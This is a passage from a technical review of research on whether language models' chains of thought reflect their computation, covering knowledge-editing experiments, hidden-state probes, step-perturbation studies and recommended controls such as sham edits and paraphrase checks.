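Kang and colleagues changed text and activations, not weights, so their warning arguably doesn't apply to knowledge edits. An edited model reads an ordinary question and writes its own chain of thought, so there is no altered passage for it to detect. The test with two copies supports this. When the copies agreed, the model always used the false number, though it could easily have worked out that 111 + 400 is not 611. Apparently it turned to another source because of a contradiction within the text, and editing the weights doesn't insert a contradiction into the text.

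However, such an edit creates contradictions inside the network. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris may still store the fact that it was built for the Seattle World's Fair. If the trace mentions the fair, the contradiction appears in the text. Edited reasoning models sometimes state a new fact and then retract it. The test with two copies also covers only the next number. When GPT-OSS-20B could continue freely, it usually questioned the false sum.

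A weight change might also cause the network to compensate, even without any contradiction. Kang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which researchers disabled one part of a network and other parts took over its work. Such a backup route could keep a direct answer the same after unlearning, so the experimenter would not notice that the model normally uses the unlearned fact. An intervention can also activate a route that the network doesn't normally use, which could lead to the opposite error.

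So the general warning applies to edited models, but the specific shift of attention in GPT-OSS-20B may not. To test this, an experimenter could give the edited model a trace that places the Space Needle in Paris and replace its attention pattern with the unedited model's pattern on a matching trace about the Eiffel Tower. If the edited model then produced "France" much more often, its attention had been shifting away from the new fact. Attention patterns from the edited model's runs on other edited facts would serve as the control.

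### Watching a model without changing it

Reading hidden states during an ordinary run avoids the problem because it changes nothing in the run. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* with small puzzles such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". They trained a linear probe at each token and layer to read each variable's value from the hidden state. They trained the probes on 10,000 puzzles and tested them on 2,000 with different sums.

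Before Qwen2.5-7B began its chain of thought on puzzles of this form, the best probe read A correctly only 17.9% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing among ten digits. For B, which takes just one addition, the figure was 50.5%. Once the chain was under way, the probes read A correctly 97.4% of the time and B every time. Nine models from four families showed a similar pattern. The models seem to work out each value around the time they write it, although the earlier 50.5% for B suggests that some of the work begins before the chain does.

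A probe can miss a value that the network stores in a more complicated form, so Kudo and colleagues also copied hidden states from one puzzle into another. The final answer depended strongly on the recent equations in the chain and only slightly on the puzzle itself. This is less informative than the probing result because the model's input already ended with "A = 1 + 5, A =", which left little need to use the question. The researchers also don't examine whether something the model computed while reading the question determines what it writes in its chain.

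The probe study's conclusion that the chain is faithful may not conflict with the mixed results from GPT-OSS-20B, because the probes follow an undisturbed run, while altering the numbers tests what a model does after a disturbance. The studies also used different models and sums. Training probes on GPT-OSS-20B's unaltered chains would show whether it represents the final sum before writing it.

### Why easy questions make poor tests

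A model can work around an altered step only if it has another way to reach the answer. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) changed one step in a correct chain of thought, removed everything after it and let the model continue. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model then reached a wrong answer. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard contains difficult reasoning tasks.

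| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9 | 22.3 | 40.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 62.8 | 65.5 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 5.1 | 2.7 | 16.8 |

For Gemma and Llama, errors carried through to the answer more often on harder sets. But the sets also differed in the kind of error, because at first only the GSM8K chains had altered numbers. The researchers therefore altered numbers in a harder arithmetic task, and Gemma reached a wrong answer 64.5% of the time. With misleading statements instead, the rates were 6.5% on GSM8K and 18.6% on the harder task. Difficulty raised the rate of wrong answers for both kinds of error, but much more for altered numbers.

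The figures for BIG-Bench Hard are probably too high. In a random sample of Gemma's continuations, human readers found that the error had carried through in 24% of BIG-Bench Hard cases, compared with 44% in the published labels. The readers' rates were 15% for MMLU and zero for GSM8K, so the order of the three sets still holds.

Jia and Mu conclude that on easy tasks the model ignores its own reasoning. The results from GPT-OSS-20B suggest that the model may instead use an intact chain and recompute the answer only when a step looks wrong. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Jia and Mu make clear that it also can't show whether the original chain described the model's internal computation. For knowledge edits, this means that a question the model can easily answer in several ways is a poor test of any one of them.

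In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) replaced free text with structures that imply a single correct decision. In one task, the model fills in a rubric for a chemistry answer and adds up the marks. Flipping an entry in the rubric should change the total by a known amount. They tested 12 models on four such tasks. The table gives average percentages calculated from the published scores for each model.

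| Task | Structure | Answer fits the model's own structure | Answer fits the edited structure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | Marking rubric | 63 | 58 | 46 |
| AVeriTeC | Answers to sub-questions about a claim | 70 | 55 | 46 |
| TabFact | Query about a table | 29 | 48 | 22 |
| CRUXEval | Record of a program's variables | 46 | 30 | 23 |

The researchers emphasise the gap between the first and last columns of figures. That gap overstates the effect of editing, because passing two tests is harder than passing one. If the results were independent, a model that followed the structure 46% of the time, edited or not, would pass both tests only 21% of the time. Comparing the first two columns is fairer, and shows that editing clearly reduced consistency on AVeriTeC and CRUXEval and made little difference on RiceChem. On TabFact, consistency was higher with editing.

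The largest drop was on CRUXEval, where Qwen3-235B's answers were consistent with its own record of the variables 74% of the time, but with an edited record only 17% of the time. The model could read the program in the prompt and work out the real result.

Somov and colleagues then had eight of the models pass the structure to a program that computed the decision. In most cases, the gap between the first and last columns fell below 3 points. They take this as a sign that many failures came from difficulty applying the rule. But in the new task the model mostly has to copy the structure, and it can copy an edited rubric correctly even if it would have ignored that rubric when deciding for itself.

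### Controls for an edited-fact experiment

The first control is a sham edit, which uses the same method and changes the weights by a similar amount but adds no new fact. The experimenter could "edit" the Space Needle's city to Seattle, where it already is, or apply a random change of the same size to the same layer. If the direct and reasoned answers diverge as often after the sham, the new fact isn't the cause. Even a single edit needs this control, because when Ren and colleagues compared answers to unrelated questions word for word, only 2.8% were unchanged after one ROME edit and 20.7% after one AlphaEdit edit. The random directions that had no effect on GPT-OSS-20B were a similar control for an intervention on activations.

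Paraphrase checks prevent the different mistake of concluding that reasoning brought back the old fact when the edit didn't cover the model's own wording. In the distilled reasoning model, rewording the question cut AlphaEdit's success rate after single edits from 43% to 24%. The most useful paraphrases are sentences from the model's own traces.

A baseline measured before the edit shows which disagreements already existed. On TabFact, the models' answers were consistent with their own queries only 29% of the time before any intervention, so an inconsistent answer after an edit means little by itself. Experimenters should repeat each question with and without a chain of thought, and also test ordinary reasoning tasks before and after the edit to catch a general loss of ability.

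Testing neighbouring facts, such as the Space Needle's height, helps to distinguish the loss of one fact from damage to everything the model knows about a subject. The model could also infer the old city, Seattle, from other facts that imply it. Testing those facts separately, before reading the traces, makes it easier to tell whether the model could have made that inference.

Using several editing methods keeps the experimenter from mistaking a quirk of one editor for a property of the model. A result that appears with fine-tuning, a targeted weight edit and a fact in the prompt is much harder to attribute to the method. After 100 edits, ROME had reduced the distilled model's mathematics score to zero, while AlphaEdit had barely changed it. In the benchmark that grades faithfulness tests, the edits also worked better with some methods than others. One editor can also behave differently across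 models. AlphaEdit kept working fairly well over long series of edits in Llama 3.1 8B but failed almost completely in Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B.

Finally, the experimenter should test natural facts as well as invented ones. Invented facts have no old answer to compete with, but they can produce spurious failures because models learn them in an unusual way. A model may reject false versions of real facts for good reasons. True recent changes, such as a new chief executive, avoid much of this problem. If the two answers diverge only when the new fact is false, the model is probably reacting to the falsehood, and the divergence is weak evidence of how it reasons with facts it accepts.
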